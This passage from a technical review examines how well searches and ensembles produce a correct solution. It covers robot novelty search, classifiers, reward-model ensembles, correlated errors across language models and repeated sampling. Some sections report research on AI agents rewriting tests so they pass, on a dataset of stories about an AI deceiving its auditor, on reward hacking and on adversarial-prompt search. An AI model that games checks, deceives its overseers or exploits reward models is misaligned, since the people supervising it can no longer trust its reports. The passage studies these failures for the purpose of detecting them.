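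The test of genomes with unequal prospects used a smaller grid with a wall, which made some mirror-image positions better starting points than others. Merging only the pairs with similar prospects cut the search effort by more than half. Merging less similar pairs as well raised it slightly, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, so the evidence for the second hypothesis is weaker than for the first.

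### The star maze

Real mazes are harder to analyze, because nobody can list all the networks that mutations might produce. Kistemaker and Whiteson therefore assumed that robots that stop in the same place have similar prospects, since fitness depends only on where a robot stops.

They then compared two descriptors, the final position alone and eight positions recorded along the route. Dropping the first seven positions should make little difference if the eight are strongly correlated, since the first seven then add little information, but it should help if the correlation is weak. The two descriptors did about equally well in the hard maze, where the correlation was high, and the final position alone did better in Lehman and Stanley's easier maze, where the correlation was lower.

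This gives another explanation for why the 400-number descriptor did no harm. In the hard maze, a robot's earlier positions largely determined where it ended up, so recording them hardly enlarged the set of behaviors the search had to explore. On this view, a long descriptor could still do harm in a task where its parts vary independently, as the irrelevant positions did on the grid.

Several other mazes fitted the hypothesis, but the star maze, which has many narrow corridors, did not. Its average correlation of 0.55 was only slightly higher than the easier maze's, so the final position alone should have been the better descriptor. But using it substantially increased the computation the search needed.

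Kistemaker and Whiteson looked at the robots' routes and found that many had got stuck in the corridors, where very different networks stopped in almost the same place. They suspect that the route a robot takes affects what its descendants can do, which would make their assumption about final positions wrong for this maze. They also leave open the possibility that the hypothesis itself is incomplete. Either way, they failed to predict which of two simple descriptors would do better, even though they had a theory of good descriptors and had drawn the maze themselves.

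### Extra features in robot swarms

*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* reports that extra features were harmless in one task and harmful in another. In the first, seven robots had to gather in one place. One descriptor recorded their average distance from the group's center every five seconds, and another recorded the number of separate clusters. Combining the two doubled the descriptor's length to 100 numbers, but the best robots scored slightly higher than with either alone. A group in many clusters is also spread out, so the two features are closely related and combining them added few new behaviors to explore.

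The choice of descriptor also affected which solutions the search found. When the descriptor was distance from the center, the search often found robots that used the walls to gather. When it was the number of clusters, the search found robots that followed one another in a line. Searches that rewarded gathering directly tended to produce only robots that drove in large circles until they met.

In the experiment where adding measures to the descriptor hurt, five robots had to share a charging station that could hold only one at a time. With the number of survivors and their average energy as the descriptor, novelty search reliably evolved groups in which four or five robots survived. Adding average speed and average distance from the station made the results significantly worse. Varying a robot's speed is easier than keeping it alive, so the search found many kinds of movement, but almost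 entirely in groups with at most one survivor.

However, one energy-saving strategy appeared less often with the shorter descriptor, which ignored speed. In this strategy, robots charge to a certain level, move a short distance away and stand almost still until their energy runs low. A descriptor can therefore make success more likely overall while making a particular solution harder to find, which is a problem for designers who need that solution.

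The shorter descriptor was also very close to the fitness function, which rewarded survival and energy. In the hard maze, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded with a descriptor taken from the fitness function. It is therefore hard to say in general whether designers should base a descriptor on the fitness function. Robots with equal fitness could have very different prospects in the maze, but this seems to have been less of a problem in the charging task.

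### Searching with two descriptors

Designers sometimes want variety in a trait that has little to do with success. In an experiment described in *Quality Diversity*, researchers wanted robots that face different ways at different times. They divided each trial into five parts and recorded the direction the robot faced most often in each. Four directions give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible patterns, and a search could produce all of them without any robot reaching the exit.

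The researchers compared searches that used directions, final position or both as descriptors, running each version 20 times in each of three mazes. In the two harder mazes, every version that used only directions made less progress toward the exit than a search that rewarded closeness to it. In the hardest maze, only one of these versions found any solutions, and it found two in its 20 runs. Every version that used final position did better than the search that rewarded closeness.

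They also computed a QD-score over the 1,024 patterns of directions. In the easiest maze, the quality-diversity searches that used directions scored higher than those that used final position. In the next maze, the two were about equal. In the hardest maze, the searches that used final position scored higher, even though the score counts variety in directions. A search that can't get past the dead ends may find every pattern, but only in robots that perform badly.

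Their solution is to use both descriptors at once but keep them separate. The most consistent version rewarded a new final position, a new pattern of directions, and higher quality than other robots with similar directions. It had one of the best QD-scores in all three mazes. MAP-Elites can do something similar by keeping two grids and offering each new candidate to both. Joining the descriptors into one would require far more cells, over a million for 1,024 patterns of directions and a 32 × 32 grid of positions.

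In the hardest maze, the combined searches made less progress toward the exit than the two best searches that used final position alone. A hospital could add a second descriptor in case the first one merged the lung rule with the drain rule, but this would help only if the second descriptor separated them.

To test whether a descriptor can lead a search past dead ends, the researchers also suggest running novelty search with that descriptor alone and checking whether it beats a search that rewards fitness. Without target labels, a hospital could run this test only on planted concepts.

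### Descriptors from task descriptions and solved problems

Some methods make the descriptor depend less on the designers' intuition. In *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) ask designers only to list the things involved in a task, such as robots, walls and a charging station, and their changing properties, and to provide a way to measure distance. A program then calculates the size, average state and spread of each group of these things, and its distance from the other groups. The descriptor consists of the average and final values of these features and the length of the trial, 21 to 27 numbers in total.

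Researchers tested automatic behavior descriptors on three group tasks for robots, including a version of the charging task. The automatic descriptors did almost as well as hand-designed ones, which had a small advantage in two of the tasks, but the researchers saw no clear difference in how the best robots behaved. All versions of novelty search beat a search that rewarded fitness alone.

However, these searches rewarded fitness as well as novelty, which probably limited the damage from irrelevant features. The hand-designed four-feature descriptor worked well in the charging task, although it had done poorly in the earlier swarm experiment. The setups differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

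Gomes and colleagues also gave more weight to features that have high mutual information with fitness. This significantly improved results in only one of the three tasks. It would help even less under a complete spurious correlation, because all the rules that fit the labels perfectly have the same training accuracy, so no feature has any mutual information with accuracy among those rules.

Meyerson and colleagues learn a descriptor from mazes that the search has already solved. They start with one feature for each combination of sensor readings and action, which gives 3,072 features in mazes without trees. Most of the weight ends up on a couple of hundred of them. The features with the most weight mostly involve moving away from the exit, which a robot has to do to escape a dead end. The better of their two learning rules outperformed other descriptors in all six kinds of maze they tried,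 with nearly every method tested on 5,000 new mazes of each kind.

The improvement was especially large in mazes in a forest, where the trees are only a distraction. The best descriptors for these mazes came from training in closed mazes, where robots never encountered trees and the method learned to ignore them. In a hospital, the same mechanism could lead the method to ignore a feature of the lung that never mattered in the diagnostic problems already solved but is essential for the new one.

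*DEI*, which evolves competing computer programs, takes its two hand-chosen descriptor features from an earlier paper on the same game. It tests the evolved programs against a fixed set of human-written programs held out from the search. This measures how well the evolved programs perform, but not how well the two features were chosen.

### How much designers have to know

Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good descriptor may be "as difficult as solving the optimization problem itself." To calculate a genome's prospects exactly, designers would need to know the fitness of every possible descendant, and then they would already know which genome was best. In practice, designers have to know which features affect success, but not how they affect it. For example, someone who wants a robot to reach a certain place can choose final position as the descriptor without knowing the route.

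The successes with rough descriptors are consistent with this, because the coarse grids kept the robot's approximate position and the 400-number record included its final one. Most of the failures came from descriptors that omitted what success depended on, such as the directions a robot faced, or included it alongside features that were easier to vary. Precision seems to matter much less than choosing the right features. The star maze shows that the obvious feature can be the wrong one, and the maze without outer walls shows that even a good descriptor can fail when the space of behaviors is too unconstrained.

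For classifiers, the list of predictions on target images corresponds to the robot's final position, because the list determines target accuracy. Designers can use this list without knowing anything about drains. But the robot's final position is only two numbers, and the maze's walls limit their values. For 100 X-rays, there are $2^{100}$ possible lists of predictions, and the training labels rule out none of them.

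How well such a descriptor works may depend on whether the network's inductive bias limits the possible behaviors, as walls do in a maze. If mutated networks produce only a modest number of prediction patterns, the long list could be as harmless as the 400-number record. If they can produce new patterns endlessly by relying on irrelevant details of the images, the search would be more like the one in the open maze, which succeeded in 5 of 100 runs. The robot experiments can't show which would happen. The tests of D-BAT and DivDis suggest that networks tend to find labelings that other networks can also learn, but there are a great many such labelings.

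Designers could make the space smaller by limiting the list to images on which they expect sensible rules to differ, but choosing those images well requires some idea of the competing rules.

### Classifiers

Much less evidence comes from classifiers. *Understanding trade-offs in classifier bias with quality-diversity optimization* (2024) uses a version of MAP-Elites to evolve classifiers for talent management. The search collects models that differ in their biases so designers can compare the trade-offs. The designers choose the kinds of bias in advance, but a hospital may not know which feature its classifier has wrongly learned to use.

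*Quality Diversity* mentions another approach from 2015, in which a search evolved many different feature detectors and a later step combined them into one classifier. No single detector had to capture the intended concept. This could suit a hospital with some target labels, since a new classifier could combine a lung detector with others from the archive. But the archive would still need to include a lung detector.

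These studies have different aims from a planted-concept test, and if anyone has run such a test on novelty search or MAP-Elites, it isn't well known. It wouldn't be hard to run one with the face or bird data sets from the disagreement experiments. Researchers should first check that the last layer of a pretrained network can express the intended concept. They could then evolve that layer, requiring every candidate to fit the training labels, and count how many runs produce a rule within the tolerance under each of several descriptors, such as predictions on target images, the share of images flagged and a person's judgments of similarity.

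## Evidence from language models and naturally occurring data

In the classifier tests so far, researchers chose both the intended concept and its rivals. In real use nobody chooses them, so a search may face rivals that its designers never thought of. Most of the evidence about such cases comes from language models. Much of it concerns ordinary ensembles and repeated sampling, not disagreement training or novelty search, but it is still evidence about whether a set of candidates includes a good one.

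### Real outcomes and faked measurements

An AI agent that is supposed to fix a program can instead rewrite the tests so that they pass. This is an example of measurement tampering, which means interfering with measurements so that an outcome looks good when it isn't. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four text data sets for testing detection methods. Daniels and colleagues tried ACE and DivDis on two of them.

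In the first, "Diamond in a Vault", each example is a short computer program. A vault starts with a diamond in it, a protector and a robber take several actions, and three measurements then check the vault for a diamond's shine, hardness and name. The intended concept is "the diamond is still there", and the alternative is "all three measurements are positive". The two always agree on a trusted set of simple programs. They can differ on an untrusted set of harder programs, for example when the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock and the protector has overwritten the other two measurements.

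In the second, "Generated Stories", GPT-4 wrote stories in which an AI with a profit target sometimes plans to deceive its auditor. GPT-4 also supplied the auditor's findings and the true outcomes, so the intended concept is GPT-4's judgment of each story.

These data sets aren't fully natural, since Roger and colleagues arranged for the tampering. But the tampering takes many forms, whereas a planted concept is usually a single feature, such as a background of land or water.

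Daniels and colleagues used a 350-million-parameter model for the vault and a 1-billion-parameter model for the stories, and averaged the results over eight random seeds. They scored each method by its AUC for ranking real successes above fake ones. ACE beat DivDis on both data sets, and DivDis beat two simple baselines. The best method on both was a probe (a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input) that used the separate measurements. Its AUC was 0.961 on the stories and 0.985 on the vault, where ACE came within 0.01 of it.

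The method trains the probe to separate failed tampering from trusted examples. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, someone has probably interfered with at least one of them. The method then applies the probe to examples where every measurement is positive, and those that resemble failed tampering are probably fake. This requires some tampering attempts to fail visibly, as they do in 15% of the untrusted vault programs.

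ACE and DivDis used no measurements from the untrusted set, so they could still work against an agent that never leaves such traces. But ACE did rely on knowing that tampering never happens in these data sets when the outcome is good. The concepts therefore disagree in only one direction, so Daniels and colleagues dropped the other disagreement group from the loss. The same fact solves the selection problem without labels, because the head that answers "no" on disputed examples must be the intended one. ACE also used a lower bound of 10% on the mix rate, which is roughly the true share of fake successes.

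DivDis was less suited to this data. About 40% of the untrusted vault programs leave the diamond in place, and about 50% have three positive measurements. If these two properties were independent, they would disagree on half of the programs, but they disagree on about a tenth. DivDis's loss favors independent concepts, so it penalizes the true pair, which may explain why ACE did better.

A high AUC doesn't establish containment at a stated tolerance, because it measures only how well a detector ranks examples. The models were very small by the standards of 2026, and Daniels and colleagues didn't test the most realistic of the four data sets, in which incorrect programs pass their tests. Roger and colleagues had found that no technique performed nearly as well on that data set as a classifier trained on the true labels.

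### Reward models that share their mistakes

Reward models provide a more natural case. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. The reward model can learn a spurious concept, such as "longer is better", even though nobody planted one in the pairs. A language model trained to get high scores then exploits the mistake.

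*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of whether an ensemble of reward models prevents reward hacking. The researchers pretrained five networks with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and network size. These reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preferences, but they disagreed about the responses of language models trained to maximize the reward from one of them. They disagreed more when they didn't share the same pretraining.

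More varied ensembles also worked better. When the largest reward models chose among sampled summaries, the choices of an ensemble with different pretraining seeds beat ordinary summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Some mistakes survived even in the more varied ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarizers for factual accuracy, every member of the ensemble led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and so did the ensemble. An assistant trained for helpfulness with a five-member ensemble wrote about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Only three of the five members led to this many lists on their own. The other two may have judged lists better, and if so, averaging the five lost that better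 judgment.

Adding members to an ensemble removes only the errors they don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves this for a language model trained on the average of $n$ reward models. If the reward models' errors are independent, the language model's expected true reward approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. If they share a bias, the language model still converges, but to the behavior that the biased average rewards most.

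Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error all the judges share. If three judges all give a response 8 out of 10, its true quality could be 8 with no error, or 3 with a shared error of 5. In general, subtracting any amount from the quality and adding it to every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

### Different developers, same wrong answers

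Using models from different developers may add less variety than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this reduces the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and the majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\bar\phi$, then $k$ judges are worth about as much as

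$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. More judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

This formula describes how well votes average out, but containment depends on how often all the candidates are wrong together, which pairwise correlations can't determine. Suppose each of three models is wrong on half of the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as it would be if their errors were independent. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the rest. Or the three might never all be wrong together, with exactly two wrong on three quarters of the questions and none wrong on the remaining quarter.

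*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and measures the joint failure rate for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition math problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), so no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on those problems. A statistical model fitted to the failures of every pair of models predicted a joint failure rate of only 2.3%.

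Pairing models from different families may help less than their lower correlation suggests. If two models wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false claim with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

At error rates of 20%, lowering the correlation $\rho$ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate of shared false acceptances from 9.8% to 8.2%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found the same drop in correlation when they paired probes on models from different families rather than the same family, but the rate of shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, it rose slightly.

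They also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both accept both claims share an error. This gives a lower limit on the share of cases where both models are wrong, which the disagreement rate can't provide. But the check misses any pair of models that accept the false claim and reject the true one. A drain detector would pass the check because it never labels the same lung both collapsed and healthy.

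### A right answer is not a right rule

Studies of many models often report how many questions at least one of them answers correctly. A high number is a weaker result than containment, because a different model may be right on each question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. The set therefore contains a good model at an error tolerance of 10% but not at 5%.

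Multiple-choice questions also make the first figure easy to reach. If every question had four options, 15 models guessing independently would produce at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions in free-response form instead of multiple choice, every model failed on the same 12.7% of them.

For a single question, though, a set of answers is much like a set of hypotheses, in that the set succeeds if at least one member is correct.

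### How coverage grows with repeated sampling

The simplest way to generate such a set is to ask one model the same question $k$ times. Researchers call the chance that at least one answer is correct coverage, or pass@k. (It is unrelated to archive coverage.) If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, average coverage over many problems is

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - (1-p)^k\big].$$

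The average is over the problems' values of $p$, and hard problems dominate it as $k$ grows. If every problem had $p = 0.5$, nine tries would leave 0.2% unsolved. If the values of $p$ were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average success rate per try would still be 50%, but $k$ tries would leave $1/(k+1)$ of the problems unsolved, which is 10% after nine tries and 1% after 99.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) presents the general theorem. If the density of $p$ near zero is about $C p^{b-1}$, the unsolved share falls like

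$$C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. A small $b$ means that many problems are nearly impossible for the model. Halving the unsolved share takes $2^{1/b}$ times as many samples, which is twice as many at $b = 1$ but 16 times as many at $b = 0.25$. More training can help. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that coverage on a set of coding problems rises faster with $k$ for models trained with more compute.

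No number of samples can solve a problem whose success rate $p$ is zero, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes such problems as beyond the model's reach. It also proves that correlated samples give lower coverage than independent samples with the same success rate.

Researchers can't reliably distinguish an impossible problem from a hard one with a limited number of samples. Suppose a model gets one try at each problem and solves half of them. Every problem could have a success probability of $p = 0.5$, in which case more tries would eventually solve them all, or half of the problems could be certain successes and the rest impossible, in which case coverage would stay at 50%. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that with $n$ tries per problem, even an unlimited number of problems doesn't determine coverage beyond $n$ tries without further assumptions.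 A forecast that a larger search will find the solution therefore depends partly on the curve that researchers choose to fit.

### Does reinforcement learning widen or narrow coverage?

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, which rewards correct answers and so makes similar answers more likely. This improves the first answer but can reduce variety. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the original models overtook the trained ones when both were given many samples per problem. On two sets of math problems, with up to 1,024 samples, only 0–1% of problems were solvable by the trained model but not the original.

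For example, suppose a model uses strategy A half the time and strategy B the other half. A solves 80% of problems, and B solves the other 20%. After training, the model uses A 95% of the time.

| | Use of strategy A | Correct on the first try | Coverage with ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| After training | 95% | 77% | 88% |

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves, for an idealized model of training, that once strategies specialize in different problems, every update that raises average first-try success lowers the chance of solving some problem.

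*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that in standard training, a model learns nothing from the problems that require new reasoning, because it never solves them and so earns no reward. The paper proposes a curriculum to overcome this limit. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports broader coverage from evolution strategies than from GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning.

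But reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow coverage. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to turn descriptions of programs into formal conditions that a computer can check. With 256 samples per problem, coverage was 96.3% after reinforcement learning and 85.7% before it. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier model didn't, and missed only one that the earlier model solved. The gap in coverage narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 samples, so the earlier model might solve some of the 33 with many more samples. A search with a realistic budget would still find more solutions after this training. Whether training helps seems to depend on the task and on how weak the starting model is.

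### Archives of programs and prompts

Quality-diversity systems use earlier answers to find different ones, which repeated sampling doesn't do. Google's AlphaEvolve combines the two ideas by keeping an archive of programs and having language models write changed versions of them. Random changes to a program usually break it, whereas a language model tends to write changes that make sense. The search can therefore reach more of the search space in practice, but it still favors the kinds of programs that the model tends to write.

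AlphaEvolve works on problems where a computer can score each program by running it. If the task is to multiply matrices faster, for example, the computer can check that a method gives the right products and count its steps. It doesn't matter if most of the archive's cells hold useless candidates, because the score identifies the good ones. *DEI* has a similar advantage, because its programs battle each other and a computer can record which ones win.

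Text is harder to score. In the search for adversarial prompts that Meta used for Llama 3, a prompt succeeds if it makes the target model respond unsafely, which a person or program has to judge. Each success reveals a weakness, but even a full archive may miss some, because the designers choose its categories and a new kind of attack may not fit any of them. The categories in *DéjàQ* have the same limitation.

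### With and without a checker

When a task has an automatic checker, designers can generate thousands of candidates and keep any that pass. If the checker is correct and no candidate passes, the search didn't generate a solution. Tests that a wrong program can pass don't count as a correct checker, as measurement tampering shows.

Without a checker, the search can fail either because no candidate was right or because selection missed one that was. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that repeated sampling must then rely on methods such as majority voting. Voting favors the most common answer, which can be a shared mistake. On the Colombian legal questions, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and the majority vote did worse than the best single model.

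Researchers who have the true answers can separate the two causes:

| Task and method of selection | No candidate right | Right candidate missed | Right answer selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models, majority vote | 1.6% | 14.1% | 84.3% |
| Mixed questions, 15 models, always the best single model | 3.3% | 4.4% | 92.3% |
| Harder mixed questions, same models, always the best single model | 3.0% | 12.0% | 85.0% |
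| School math, 32 answers from one small model, average of five judges | 63.3% | 26.7% | 10.0% |

The second and third rows come from Chen, who identified the best model with hindsight. Chen also trained routers to predict from the wording of a question which model would be right. On the first set of mixed questions, the routers achieved almost none of the possible improvement over the best single model.

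The last row comes from Afrin and Shihab. Their small model usually failed to generate a correct answer, and even when it did, the judges picked it only about a quarter of the time. They tried other ways of combining the judges' scores, but none was clearly better than a plain average. More samples could reduce the failures in the first column, but they would also give the judges more wrong answers to overrate.

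A successful selection shows that the candidate set contained the intended generalization, but only for that question or data set. If a hospital selects a bad X-ray classifier without using labels, it can't tell whether the candidate set contained a better one, so it doesn't know whether to improve the search or the selection.

Some natural data has no single intended concept. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) studies data sets of abusive and hateful language whose annotators often disagree, sometimes because several labels are reasonable. Its method adjusts how much an ensemble's members disagree and brings their combined predictions closer to the spread of human opinions. That doesn't establish whether any member follows a particular annotator's idea of abuse. Designers who want that annotator's rule would have to test each member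 against that annotator's labels.
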